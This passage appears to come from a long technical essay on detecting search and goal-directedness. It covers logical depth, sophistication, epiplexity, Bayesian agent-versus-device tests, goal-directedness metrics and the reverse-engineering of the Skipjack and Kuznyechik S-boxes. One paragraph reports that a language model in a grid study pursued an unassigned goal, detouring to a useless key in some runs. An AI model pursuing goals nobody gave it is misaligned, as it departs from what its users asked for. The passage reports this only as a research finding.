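With m blocks and a search program of c bits, the search has an advantage of mk − c bits. In this example, the advantage is zero at 100 blocks and 36,000 bits at 1,000 blocks, where a quick origin for the nonces would require a coincidence of that many bits.

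The middle row of the table shows the effect of the significance parameter. Allowing 20,000 extra bits reduces the depth from 10^15 trials to a billion, because each bit of a nonce stored in the program halves the search for that nonce. Allowing 20 extra bits saves only about 1% of the work, even if the program uses them in the best way, as a one-bit hint for each of 20 blocks. If there were only one block and the observer already had the search program, the same 20 bits would cut the work by a factor of a million. A long chain therefore makes the estimate of depth larger and less sensitive to small changes in the significance parameter.

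Yudkowsky's count would also give each nonce 40 bits of optimization, but it would not show, as depth does, that no quick rule is available for the nonces.

Anyone who knows Bitcoin's rules needs much less evidence. The rules were public before the nonce appeared, so this observer does not have to count the bits needed to describe them. One valid nonce is then trillion-to-one evidence against the idea that somebody wrote down a number without testing it.

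All this depends on the hash behaving like a random function. If someone found a formula that gave valid nonces directly, it would be a short, fast program, and the nonces would have been shallow all along. Nobody has proved that Bitcoin's hash function has no such shortcut. The theory of depth in general lacks a similar proof. Bennett points out that every long computation that uses little memory might have a much faster equivalent, an open question known as P versus PSPACE.

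The evidence also disappears for an observer who has the nonces but not the blocks. The search program needs the blocks, and including a block in the program takes far more than the 40 bits it would save. Without the blocks, the nonces are a list of 40-bit numbers that look like coin tosses, and printing them is the best available description. Bennett allows for such cases by defining depth relative to other data. A string y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow.

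Two strings can each be shallow but form a deep pair. For example, suppose we toss a coin for each bit of a deep string and flip the bit if the coin lands heads. The resulting string looks like coin tosses, just as the record of the tosses does, but anyone who has both can recover the deep string in one quick pass.

### Sophistication

Logical depth measures how long the best description takes to run. Sophistication measures how much of that description states a pattern, leaving out the part that only fills in random detail. Take a 1,000-bit string with a zero in every odd position and a coin toss in every even one. An efficient description has two parts. The first specifies a set, "all 1,000-bit strings with zeros in the odd positions", and the second uses 500 bits to pick one member. In general, picking out a member of a set S takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Sophistication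 is the length of the shortest first part that still belongs to a nearly optimal description:

soph_c(x) = the minimum of K(S) over all finite sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log2 |S| ≤ K(x) + c

For a string of zeros, the set can contain just that string, and for a record of coin tosses, it can contain every string of the same length. Both sets have short descriptions, so both strings have low sophistication, just as both are shallow. Antunes and colleagues give a contrasting example, a table that lists which programs shorter than n bits eventually halt. The table can be described in only about n bits, but its structure is very complicated.

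Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, described sophistication as the amount of planning that went into a string and depth as its "evolvedness". For infinite strings Koppel proved the two equivalent after a suitable translation between them. The translation is necessary because one is a length and the other a time. For finite strings, Antunes and colleagues use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts. They apply it in reverse:

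bb(t) = the length of the shortest program that halts after at least t steps

They proved that bb(depth) and sophistication agree to within a multiple of log |x|, where |x| is the length of the string, provided that c can shift by a similar amount. In one half of the argument, a first part of s bits must work with every possible second part, so a program can run it on all of them and record the longest time. That time is an upper limit on the running time, and it takes only about s bits to specify. Bédard showed that the equivalence can fail when the observer has side information that helps to solve the halting problem.

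After the rescaling, ordinary searches are no longer detectable, because the Busy Beaver function grows faster than any computable function and a very short program can count to 10^15, or even to 10^1000. Finding the 1,000 nonces took 10^15 trials, but given the blocks, their sophistication is at most about 4,000 bits, the length of the search program. It would stay within that limit even if the chain grew to a million blocks.

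Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) argue more generally, in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that a short program using random numbers almost always produces an output of low sophistication. The set of outputs about as probable as the one observed has a short description, and the observed output is almost always a typical member of that set. The argument also covers a briefly described evolutionary algorithm that runs for a fixed number of generations, however many, so low sophistication is no evidence against search.

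High sophistication would be strong evidence of a long computation. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) proved this in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* for effective complexity, a measure closely related to sophistication. If a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, its logical depth, the time needed to compute it from a short description, must be astronomically large. Otherwise, the depth can be arbitrarily small.

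### What an observer can prove

No program can compute logical depth or sophistication. A highly sophisticated string must also have high Kolmogorov complexity (K), so the fixed ceiling on provable lower bounds for K applies to sophistication too. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that this ceiling is often no more than a few thousand bits. Mathematicians know that highly sophisticated strings exist, but they cannot prove that any particular string is one of them.

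Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues showed that for infinitely many strings, raising c slightly lowers the sophistication by three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c, not a single number.

Depth is easier to establish than shallowness. Given a slow program for a string, an observer can run all other programs of comparable length up to some time limit and check that none prints the string. This takes exponential effort, but it proves that the string is deep. No similar check proves that a string is shallow, because a shorter and slower program may always turn up later.

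Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask how likely such a late discovery is. For each running time r, they consider the shortest program that prints a string within r steps. A string is deep if this length keeps dropping substantially even when r is very large. They prove that, under several ways of weighting strings, the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. Tests on three simple universal computing systems gave the same result. This is a good reason to give up after a long fruitless effort, but it is an average over many strings, so it offers little protection against a string that someone has deliberately disguised, for example with a cipher.

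### Epiplexity: structure within a time limit

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids some of these problems by limiting the observer's computing time. It applies to a random variable X, which in practice stands for a whole dataset, and to a time limit T. The observer considers only programs that assign a probability to every possible value of X and can also generate samples, all within time T. Among these, let P* be the program P that minimizes

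|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over X. The sum is the familiar total of the bits for the explanation and the bits for the data given the explanation. The length |P*| is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

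A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses. Kolmogorov complexity sets no time limit, so the output's complexity is little more than k bits, however large n is. Yet Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's entropy is nearly n bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. They also proved that epiplexity can grow without limit, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the proof guarantees growth only in proportion to log n, far slower than they see in some natural data.

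One way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and track its loss, which measures in bits how poorly the network predicts the data. The loss falls as the network learns, and the area between the loss curve and its final level approximates the number of bits of information the network has learned. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. The first method usually gives larger estimates, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

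Finzi and colleagues simulated cellular automata and chaotic equations. A simple deterministic rule can create structure for an observer who lacks the time to rerun it. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules for switching cells on and off produce gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. A learner with little time does better to recognise the gliders than to compute every cell. In other experiments, they changed only the order in which a network received its data. Some orders led to higher epiplexity and better performance on new tasks, even though the training loss was worse. They also use epiplexity to explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images.

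Epiplexity is less useful for telling whether someone searched. It needs a distribution or a large dataset, and it does not detect the work in the nonces. An observer can check a nonce with one hash, but the definition also requires a program that can generate valid nonces within the time limit. If the limit is too short for the search, each nonce counts as about 40 bits of noise.

### Deep without search, shallow after search

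A deep output is evidence of a long computation, but that computation need not have compared candidates. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, gives the example of a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. The row starts as a repeating pattern with one irregularity, from which an increasingly intricate wake spreads. For a long time, the row's depth increases with the number of steps run, although the automaton has no criterion and rejects no candidates.

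The cryptocurrency Chia is a practical example. Baig and colleagues explain that its blocks record disk space and a number of sequential computing steps. The steps come from a verifiable delay function, which typically squares a number repeatedly and gives a result that others can check quickly. As far as anyone knows, reproducing the result takes as long as computing it did, but the computation involves no trial and error.

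Whether extra machines speed up a computation is a partial way to tell search from simulation. A thousand machines find a nonce about a thousand times faster than one machine does, but they can't speed up repeated squaring this way, because each step needs the result of the one before. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) proposes measuring depth in parallel steps, counting simultaneous operations as one. By this measure, blind trial and error loses most of its depth when there are enough processors, while a step-by-step calculation keeps it. But many searches are not blind. FunSearch, for example, builds each new function on earlier ones, so much of its work is also sequential.

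A pattern can also look complicated without being deep. Aaronson and colleagues simulated cream mixing into coffee on a grid and measured complexity by how far a blurred picture of the cup could be compressed. When the particles interacted, this complexity rose as tendrils formed and fell again once the liquids had mixed. They object to logical depth as a measure of complexity because short, fast programs can create very intricate patterns. This is a serious problem if depth is meant to measure how interesting a pattern is. It also means that an observer can't infer how much computation took place from how intricate the output looks.

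Conversely, a search can leave a shallow result, because depth depends on the quickest plausible route to an output, whatever route the process took. If one candidate in eight passes the test, the search ends after about eight trials and leaves almost no trace. An exhaustive search for the million-digit string with the most ones leaves no trace, because a loop prints the same string at once. Even the best matching of 100 people to 100 jobs is shallow for someone who has the table of suitability scores, because standard algorithms find it in roughly a million steps, without going through the 100! possible matchings.

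Evidence of a long history can also disappear. If Bennett's automaton runs for a time exponential in its size, a typical row becomes shallow again. A program that recomputed the row from the start would have to include the exact number of steps, which by then takes about as many bits as the row itself. A program that prints the row is just as short and much faster.

The slow growth law implies that if a system quickly produces an output that is deep relative to its input, the system must already have contained that depth. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules alone by playing against itself. If its network immediately picks moves that take a long time to work out from the rules, the computation must have happened during training. A single chess move is too little evidence, since specifying one of about 35 legal moves takes only five bits.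 Listing moves for 1,000 positions would take about 5,000 bits, barely more than the few thousand bits of overhead in a program that works them out.

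## Agent or device: a Bayesian test on movements in a grid

A system that acts over time leaves a record of what it did in each situation, not just a finished string, and an observer can ask which kind of explanation best predicts that record. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares device explanations, which state which output follows which input, with agent explanations, which state the function that the system optimizes and derive the outputs from it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who contrasted predicting a thing's behavior from its physics with predicting it from the beliefs and desires the thing would have if it were rational.

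A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, picks strong moves even without AlphaGo's tree search. Describing the network mechanically means listing a great many weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words, so Orseau and colleagues consider it a strong case for the agent explanation. An agent in their sense therefore need not search, as long as a goal predicts its behavior well.

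### The formulas

Let x be the inputs a system received and y the outputs it gave. Each explanation is a weighted average over a list of hypotheses:

M_d(y | x) = the sum over devices d of w_d × d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = the sum over goals u of w_u × π_u(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to the outputs, π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u gives to them, and the weights w are prior probabilities. Agents and devices each start with a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule gives

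P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the ideal version, both lists contain every computable hypothesis, weighted by 2^-length as in Solomonoff's scheme. But a search program is also a short program. A planner with a goal written into it maps inputs to outputs, so it appears on the list of devices too, and the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more bits than the length of a general planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes running time, which lowers the weight of devices that plan. Their scheme doesn't penalize agents for planning time, however, and then almost anything might look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal to compensate. I see no principled reason for a factor of exactly two.

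### Six paths through a grid

The experiments used short lists instead. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and what is in the next cell (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons). This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or about 3 × 10^14, possible rule tables. The agent list has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon.

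Agents may make mistakes. At each step an agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If there is exactly one best move at every step, a path of T moves with k mistakes has probability

π_u = (1/3)^k / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k mistakes among T moves. A flawless path of 20 moves costs log2 21, or 4.4 bits, plus 2 bits to say which balloon was the goal. Twenty random moves would cost 40 bits.

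The table gives the cost of six paths under each explanation, converted to bits. Every bit of difference doubles the odds.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
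| Towards magenta, then off to green | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to one. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because that balloon is so hard to reach that even a poor route to it is unlikely without the goal of getting there.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the lists. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without that option, the agent explanation takes 132.9 bits, 40 more than the device explanation. For the random moves, the formula gives a device a probability of 92%, but a random choice among the four moves at each step would have taken exactly 200 bits, fewer than either explanation. The test has no option for "neither", so it reports the better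 of two poor fits.

In this simulator an experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves. The test therefore classifies the path, whatever produced it.

### What a detour costs

Suppose an object stands at the left end of an empty corridor in a 16-by-16 grid, with a target ten cells to the right. It moves right ten times and arrives. The rule "always go right" takes 2 bits to name one of four directions. The goal "reach the target by the shortest route" takes 8 bits to name one of 256 cells, plus an assumed 100 bits for a planner that works out routes. The rule is therefore 106 bits ahead, and repeating the walk in the empty corridor would never change that, because both hypotheses predict every move.

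Now someone puts a wall across the corridor. The only way round it is two cells up, past the wall and two cells down, and the object takes it. Four of its 14 moves are not to the right, so the rule has to list them as exceptions. There are 1,001 ways to place four exceptions among 14 moves, so specifying their positions takes 10 bits. Each exception could have gone in any of three directions, so specifying the four directions takes another 6.3 bits. Both explanations also have to state how many exceptions there were, which takes the same number of bits for each. The planner predicts the whole detour from the new map and needs no exceptions.

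A single detour adds about 16 bits of exceptions to the rule and leaves it 90 bits ahead. If the experimenter keeps changing the layout, the object keeps finding the shortest route, and each detour adds a similar number of bits, the planner takes the lead at the seventh detour. If the planner had required no bits to describe and there had been only four possible goals, as in the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, the two explanations would have been level in the empty corridor, and the first detour would have put the agent 16 bits ahead. The number of obstacles an observer needs depends mostly on how many bits it takes to describe the planner.

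The result also depends on the obstacles. The rule "Go right, and when blocked go up until the way is clear, then come back down" predicts every detour of this one shape and might take only 30 bits more to describe than the original rule. It would fail at a U-shaped dead end, where the shortest way out begins with steps away from the target, and it would also fail if the target moved. A change is informative when the planner and the best rival rule predict different moves.

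This is the perturbation test, which is much older than computers. In a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, William James observed that air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an inverted jar, although a slight sideways movement would free them. Romeo, by contrast, finds another way to reach Juliet when a wall separates them. Yudkowsky's condition that a system's end should stay predictable when someone disturbs the system is a version of the same idea.

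A device that had stored all seven detours would pass the test for an agent. Listing its moves takes about 16 bits for each layout, just as listing the exceptions does, so the bit count still points to a planner even though the device does no planning. Like Block's conversation machine, the device behaves differently from a planner only in a case missing from its table.

### The bottle cap and the ball in the valley

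A cruder way to judge by effects is to say that a system optimizes whatever would score much lower if the system were absent or behaved at random. Daniel Filan's 2018 counterexample is a bottle cap, an example that Hubinger and colleagues later borrowed. Without the cap the water would escape, so the cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan's other example is the liver. Its owner could not earn money without it, so the liver would oddly count as maximizing the owner's bank balance.

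Removing the suspected optimizer can also give the wrong sign. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines a fairly good go player with the champion Shin Jinseo standing behind, ready to take over if the player blunders or vanishes. Removing the player would improve the chance of winning, even though the player is not trying to lose.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) tests for optimization by perturbation instead of removal. An optimizing system is one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The bottle cap fails, because the water starts where it ends up, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Billiard balls fail too, since nudging one changes where they all come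 to rest. A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies, because it will still converge to the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through.

Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops, whereas a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The robot's system is robust to more kinds of disturbance, which Flint treats as a difference of degree. Altair's use of the word "optimization" also covers a rolling ball, and neither it nor Flint's definition separates search from a short rule. Even the square-root program only computes a slope and takes a step, without comparing estimates.

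Flint's notion of retargetability comes closer. Changing a few memory cells in the robot can send the ball to a different place, and no comparably small change to the valley will do that. If a system stores a criterion, one would expect it to have a small, separate part that fixes the destination. However, a thermostat has such a part, its dial, and does not search. A review published with Flint's essay also objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and the review argues that this sets agents apart from bacteria or a warming climate.

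*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) changes the consequences of actions instead of putting obstacles in the way. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, choosing left becomes better. A mouse whose goal is the cheese should switch to left once it has learned the new conditions.

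That last proviso is needed because a searcher that doesn't learn of a change will carry on as before. Kenton and colleagues also criticise the test of Orseau and colleagues because it uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly may look optimal, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. When a system makes only one two-way choice, its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress.

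A thermostat is not an agent under their own definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. The same holds for most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which adapt only when someone retrains them. The definition therefore places the goal-directedness in the process that made the policy. The search also took place there if the policy merely stores results, but a network with fixed weights could still plan from a map in its input, so fixed weights alone do not rule out further planning.

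### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the agent explanation into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a utility function, they take a family of model agents that choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the utility expected from it). At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best action. The score for a policy π is

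MEG(π) = the maximum over β of E[the sum over decisions of (log π_β(action) − log(1/n))]

where E is the average over what π does and n is the number of available actions. In words, the score measures how much better than blind guessing the best-fitting model agent predicts the system. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural-log units, or 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 0.69, which is one bit. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores one bit, since a negative β predicts it perfectly.

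MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff. Scores fell as they mixed more random moves into a good policy. They also fell, even for optimal policies, when the goal area grew from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the utility function was instead fitted to the policy's behavior, the score stayed high. The fitted function favored the nearest goal squares, a narrower goal than the experimenters had set.

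MEG compares the agent with random behaviour and never with a device, which is a serious gap when the question is whether an output came from search or from a short rule. In the empty corridor, "always go right" would get the highest possible score for reaching the target, and the calculation would include no rival rule. MacDermott and colleagues also note that the score depends on which situations the system meets, and that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility function may refer to them. They avoid this trivial result by choosing which variables count as possible goals.

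An incompetent searcher is a problem for all these tests. Something that compares routes carefully but misreads the map will bump into walls, and its path may look like a poor rule or like noise. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for ability:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

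"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" describes tests in which language models built towers from blocks. Skills such as measuring a block were tested separately to estimate what each model could achieve. Suppose random two-block towers average 15 cm, a model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness score is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random. Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements before building. The score separates unwillingness from inability, but a practised rule that uses every skill fully would also score 1.

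Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for the mistaken map in the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They had the model cross grids one move at a time and trained a probe to decode what the model represented in each cell. The decoded maps had about 70% of cells right. Averaged over conditions, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from a bad map, though errors in the decoded map will make some wrong moves look right by luck. Activation patching changed the model's choices only when applied to all layers at once, so Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the map that the probe reads.

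In their behavioural tests, the model also pursued a goal that nobody had assigned. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but including a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An observer who considered only the goal "reach the exit" would have counted those moves as mistakes.

### The observer's frame

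Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no list of conditions for agency is neutral. They take four conditions from the earlier literature: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each depends on a choice by the observer. The boundary of a person with a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether something originates an action depends on which variables the causal model contains. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change of policy does.

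*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also holds that the same behaviour can generally be interpreted as that of many different agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just food. In a grid where every path ends in a black hole, a mouse that wanted to reach the hole would move the same way as one that did not.

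The dependence is real, but I think Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices "arbitrary". Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they mention predictive power as one way to choose between frames. Further experiments can also resolve many of the ambiguities. Swapping the cheese for a different piece, or for bread, separates goals that the first run could not, and a grid with an exit would show which mice wanted the black hole. But no experiment can settle what a mouse will do in a layout that hasn't been tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

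Even a list fixed before the experiment may leave out the rule that produced the movements. If the list in the corridor example had left out the wall-avoiding rule, a series of similar detours would have led to strong odds in favour of a planner, even though there was none.

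## Two secret cipher tables: Skipjack and Kuznyechik

A perturbation test needs a running system, but cryptographers sometimes have only a finished table. Many ciphers contain an S-box (substitution box), a small lookup table that replaces one short group of bits with another. The S-boxes in Skipjack, an American cipher, and Kuznyechik, a Russian one, map each 8-bit input to an 8-bit output. No two inputs share an output, so each table is a permutation of the numbers 0 to 255. There are 256! such permutations, or about 2^1684.

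A cipher sends a message through its S-box many times and mixes the bits between passes by simple addition. The S-box is usually the only nonlinear step, and without it an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations. Cryptographers therefore expect designers to explain how they chose the table. Perrin and Bonnetain (2019), in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, complain that neither the US National Security Agency (NSA), which designed Skipjack, nor its Russian counterpart, the FSB, does this. Outsiders had to infer how each table was made from its 256 numbers.

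### Skipjack: too good for chance at one thing

Cryptographers judge an S-box by how well it resists two standard attacks. One of them, differential cryptanalysis, exploits a change in the input that often causes one particular change in the output. In Skipjack's table, the most frequent such pair of changes occurs for 12 of the 256 inputs, which is normal for a random permutation.

An attacker using linear cryptanalysis looks for a group of input bits whose parity (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones) helps predict the parity of a group of output bits. A prediction is useless if it holds for exactly 128 of the 256 inputs. There are 255 × 255 = 65,025 pairs of groups to check, and the largest deviation from 128 averages about 35 across random permutations. In Skipjack's table, the largest deviation is 28, and only three pairs reach it.

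In 2015 Alex Biryukov and Léo Perrin estimated how often a random permutation would have deviations as low as the table's. They treated the 65,025 deviations as independent draws from a known distribution. The chance that no deviation exceeds 28 was 2^-25.6. The chance that no deviation exceeds 28 and at most three pairs reach it was 2^-54.4, or about one in 2 × 10^16. They concluded that the NSA had neither drawn the table at random nor drawn many tables and kept the best, which would have taken about 2^55 tables.

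Biryukov and Perrin then wrote a procedure that produces similar tables. It starts from a random permutation and assigns it a penalty that weights large deviations far more than small ones. It repeatedly finds one of the largest deviations, swaps two table entries to reduce it, and keeps the swap if the penalty falls. They made 100 tables this way, ending each run when the penalty had dropped to about Skipjack's level. The tables closely resembled Skipjack's in their linear and differential properties.

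The resemblance between the generated tables and Skipjack's is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers took the search's stopping point from Skipjack's own score and chose the penalty because it worked. When they penalised only the largest deviation, the tables were quite unlike Skipjack's. A penalty based on squared deviations is useless because the squares have the same sum for every permutation. Other guided searches might fit equally well.

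They also looked for a short rule and ruled out several common constructions, including power functions like the one behind the S-box of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. A short rule could still exist, but the evidence favours a search, because the table is unusually good at something a cipher designer would want and nobody has found anything else remarkable about it.

The 54 bits alone would not show that the table came from a guided search, because describing such a search from scratch takes more than 54 bits. Background knowledge shortens the description enough. Designers are known to optimise S-boxes, and resistance to linear attack is one of perhaps a dozen properties that any analyst would check, so specifying it takes only about four bits. An NSA memo of 25 August 1992, released under freedom-of-information law, provides a further hint, since it records that the agency revised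 Skipjack's table and changed nothing else. The first linear attack on DES, the American standard cipher of the time, had not yet been published, and any link between the revision and such attacks is speculation.

### The Russian table and its official history

The hash function Streebog became a Russian standard in 2012, and the cipher Kuznyechik followed in 2015. Both use the same S-box. The specification names it π, though it is unrelated to the number pi, and gives it only as a list that begins 252, 238, 221, 17.

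In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* (2018), Shishkin and Marshalko, two members of the Russian side, wrote that the designers obtained the table in 2007 by "pseudo-random search". The designers wanted strong resistance to differential and linear attack, high algebraic degree, few simple equations linking inputs to outputs, and no number that maps to itself. Shishkin and Marshalko also wrote that "no secret structure was enforced". Shishkin had told a Russian conference in 2013 that tables from random search are not optimal but lack a pronounced analytical structure that an attacker could use.

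Shishkin gave more detail in April 2019 to the cryptography working group at ISO, the international standards body. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records his explanation that the designers drew candidate tables independently at random and stopped looking for better ones when they were "exhausted". According to the report, they picked the entries one byte at a time and checked afterwards that the result was a permutation. Taken literally, this method would almost never produce a permutation, because 256 random bytes are all different with probability 2^-364. *ISO Update* (Perrin, 2020) reports that the designers privately described a Fisher-Yates shuffle, a standard method that gives every permutation the same probability.

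### Three decompositions

A decomposition is a sequence of simpler operations that reproduces the table. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko announced the first one for π in *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob* (2015), after noticing patterns in a picture of the table's linear deviations. Their decomposition recodes the input as two 4-bit halves and combines them by multiplication and inversion in a number system with 16 elements. It then passes the results through small tables, one of which is used only when one half is zero. The decomposition more than halved the size of a hardware circuit for π, but the researchers found the choice of components puzzling.

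Perrin and Udovenko came across another decomposition while studying BelT, a cipher from Belarus. In *Exponential S-Boxes* they showed that π is close to a logarithm in a number system with 256 elements, followed by a layer of integer arithmetic that they could not simplify. The two decompositions had almost nothing in common, and neither looked like a natural way to build an S-box. Perrin and Udovenko conjectured that both were side effects of an undiscovered "master decomposition".

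Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found a third that explains the other two. Perrin called it TKlog, after TK-26, the Russian committee behind both standards. It works in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In the field with 256 elements, addition is the bitwise operation XOR, written ⊕. Every element except 0 is a power of one element α, with an exponent from 0 to 254. Since 255 = 17 × 15, each exponent has the form i + 17j. The rule for π is then

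π(0) = κ(0)

π(α^(17j)) = κ(16 − j), for j from 1 to 15

π(α^(i + 17j)) = κ(16 − i) ⊕ α^(17·s(j)), for i from 1 to 16 and j from 0 to 14

Here s is a fixed shuffle of the numbers 0 to 14, with s(0) = 0. The function κ takes a number from 0 to 15. It starts from 252 and XORs in 18 if the number's 1 bit is set, 38 if its 2 bit is set, 36 if its 4 bit is set, and 48 if its 8 bit is set.

The first three entries of the table are easy to check. Input 0 gives κ(0) = 252. Input 1 is α^255 = α^(17 × 15), so j is 15 and the output is κ(1) = 252 ⊕ 18 = 238. Input 2 is α, so i is 1, j is 0 and the output is κ(15) ⊕ 1 = 220 ⊕ 1 = 221.

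The rule sorts the nonzero inputs into 17 groups of 15 according to i. In 16 of these groups, i determines one part of the output and j determines the other, and all 16 use the same shuffle s. Shishkin had said that random search avoids this kind of analytical structure.

### Counting the tables and counting the programs

Changing the constants produces other TKlogs. There are 16 suitable versions of the field, about 2^30.3 choices for the four numbers that κ adds, 2^8 for its starting value and 15! for the shuffle. Multiplying these gives about 2^82.6 TKlogs, out of about 2^1684 possible permutations, so a random permutation is a TKlog with probability of about 2^-1601.

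This figure has a weakness, because Perrin defined the family after studying π. Any table belongs to some tiny family defined afterwards to include it, just as any string passes the test "equal to this exact string". Perrin warns against such properties, giving the example of counting how many entries a table shares with π. By that measure π looks extremely improbable, but any other table would too if the count were of entries shared with that table instead.

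Program length avoids the problem because it counts the description of the family as well as the constants. *Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) takes its evidence from a code-golf site, where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. One program generates the table π in 165 characters of C, or 1,155 bits at 7 bits per character. Another does it in 78 bytes of machine code for ordinary PC processors, or 624 bits.

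Fewer than 2^625 bit strings have a length of 624 bits or less, and each can be a program for at most one table. The fraction of permutations with so short a program is therefore below

2^625 / 2^1684 = 2^-1059

This is the counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity, applied to a real table. It needs only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program and no assumption about what makes a good S-box.

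However, a short program does not by itself refute the designers' account of a "pseudo-random" search, because every table that a pseudorandom generator shuffles also has a short description, made up of the generator, the seed and the shuffling routine. But the short programs for π use logarithms in a finite field. An ordinary generator with, say, a 64-bit seed could have produced at most 2^64 first tables, and there would be no reason to expect any of them to be a TKlog. Program length therefore addresses the suspicion that Perrin tailored the family to fit π, while the TKlog count addresses the claim that the search was pseudorandom.

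### Anomalies

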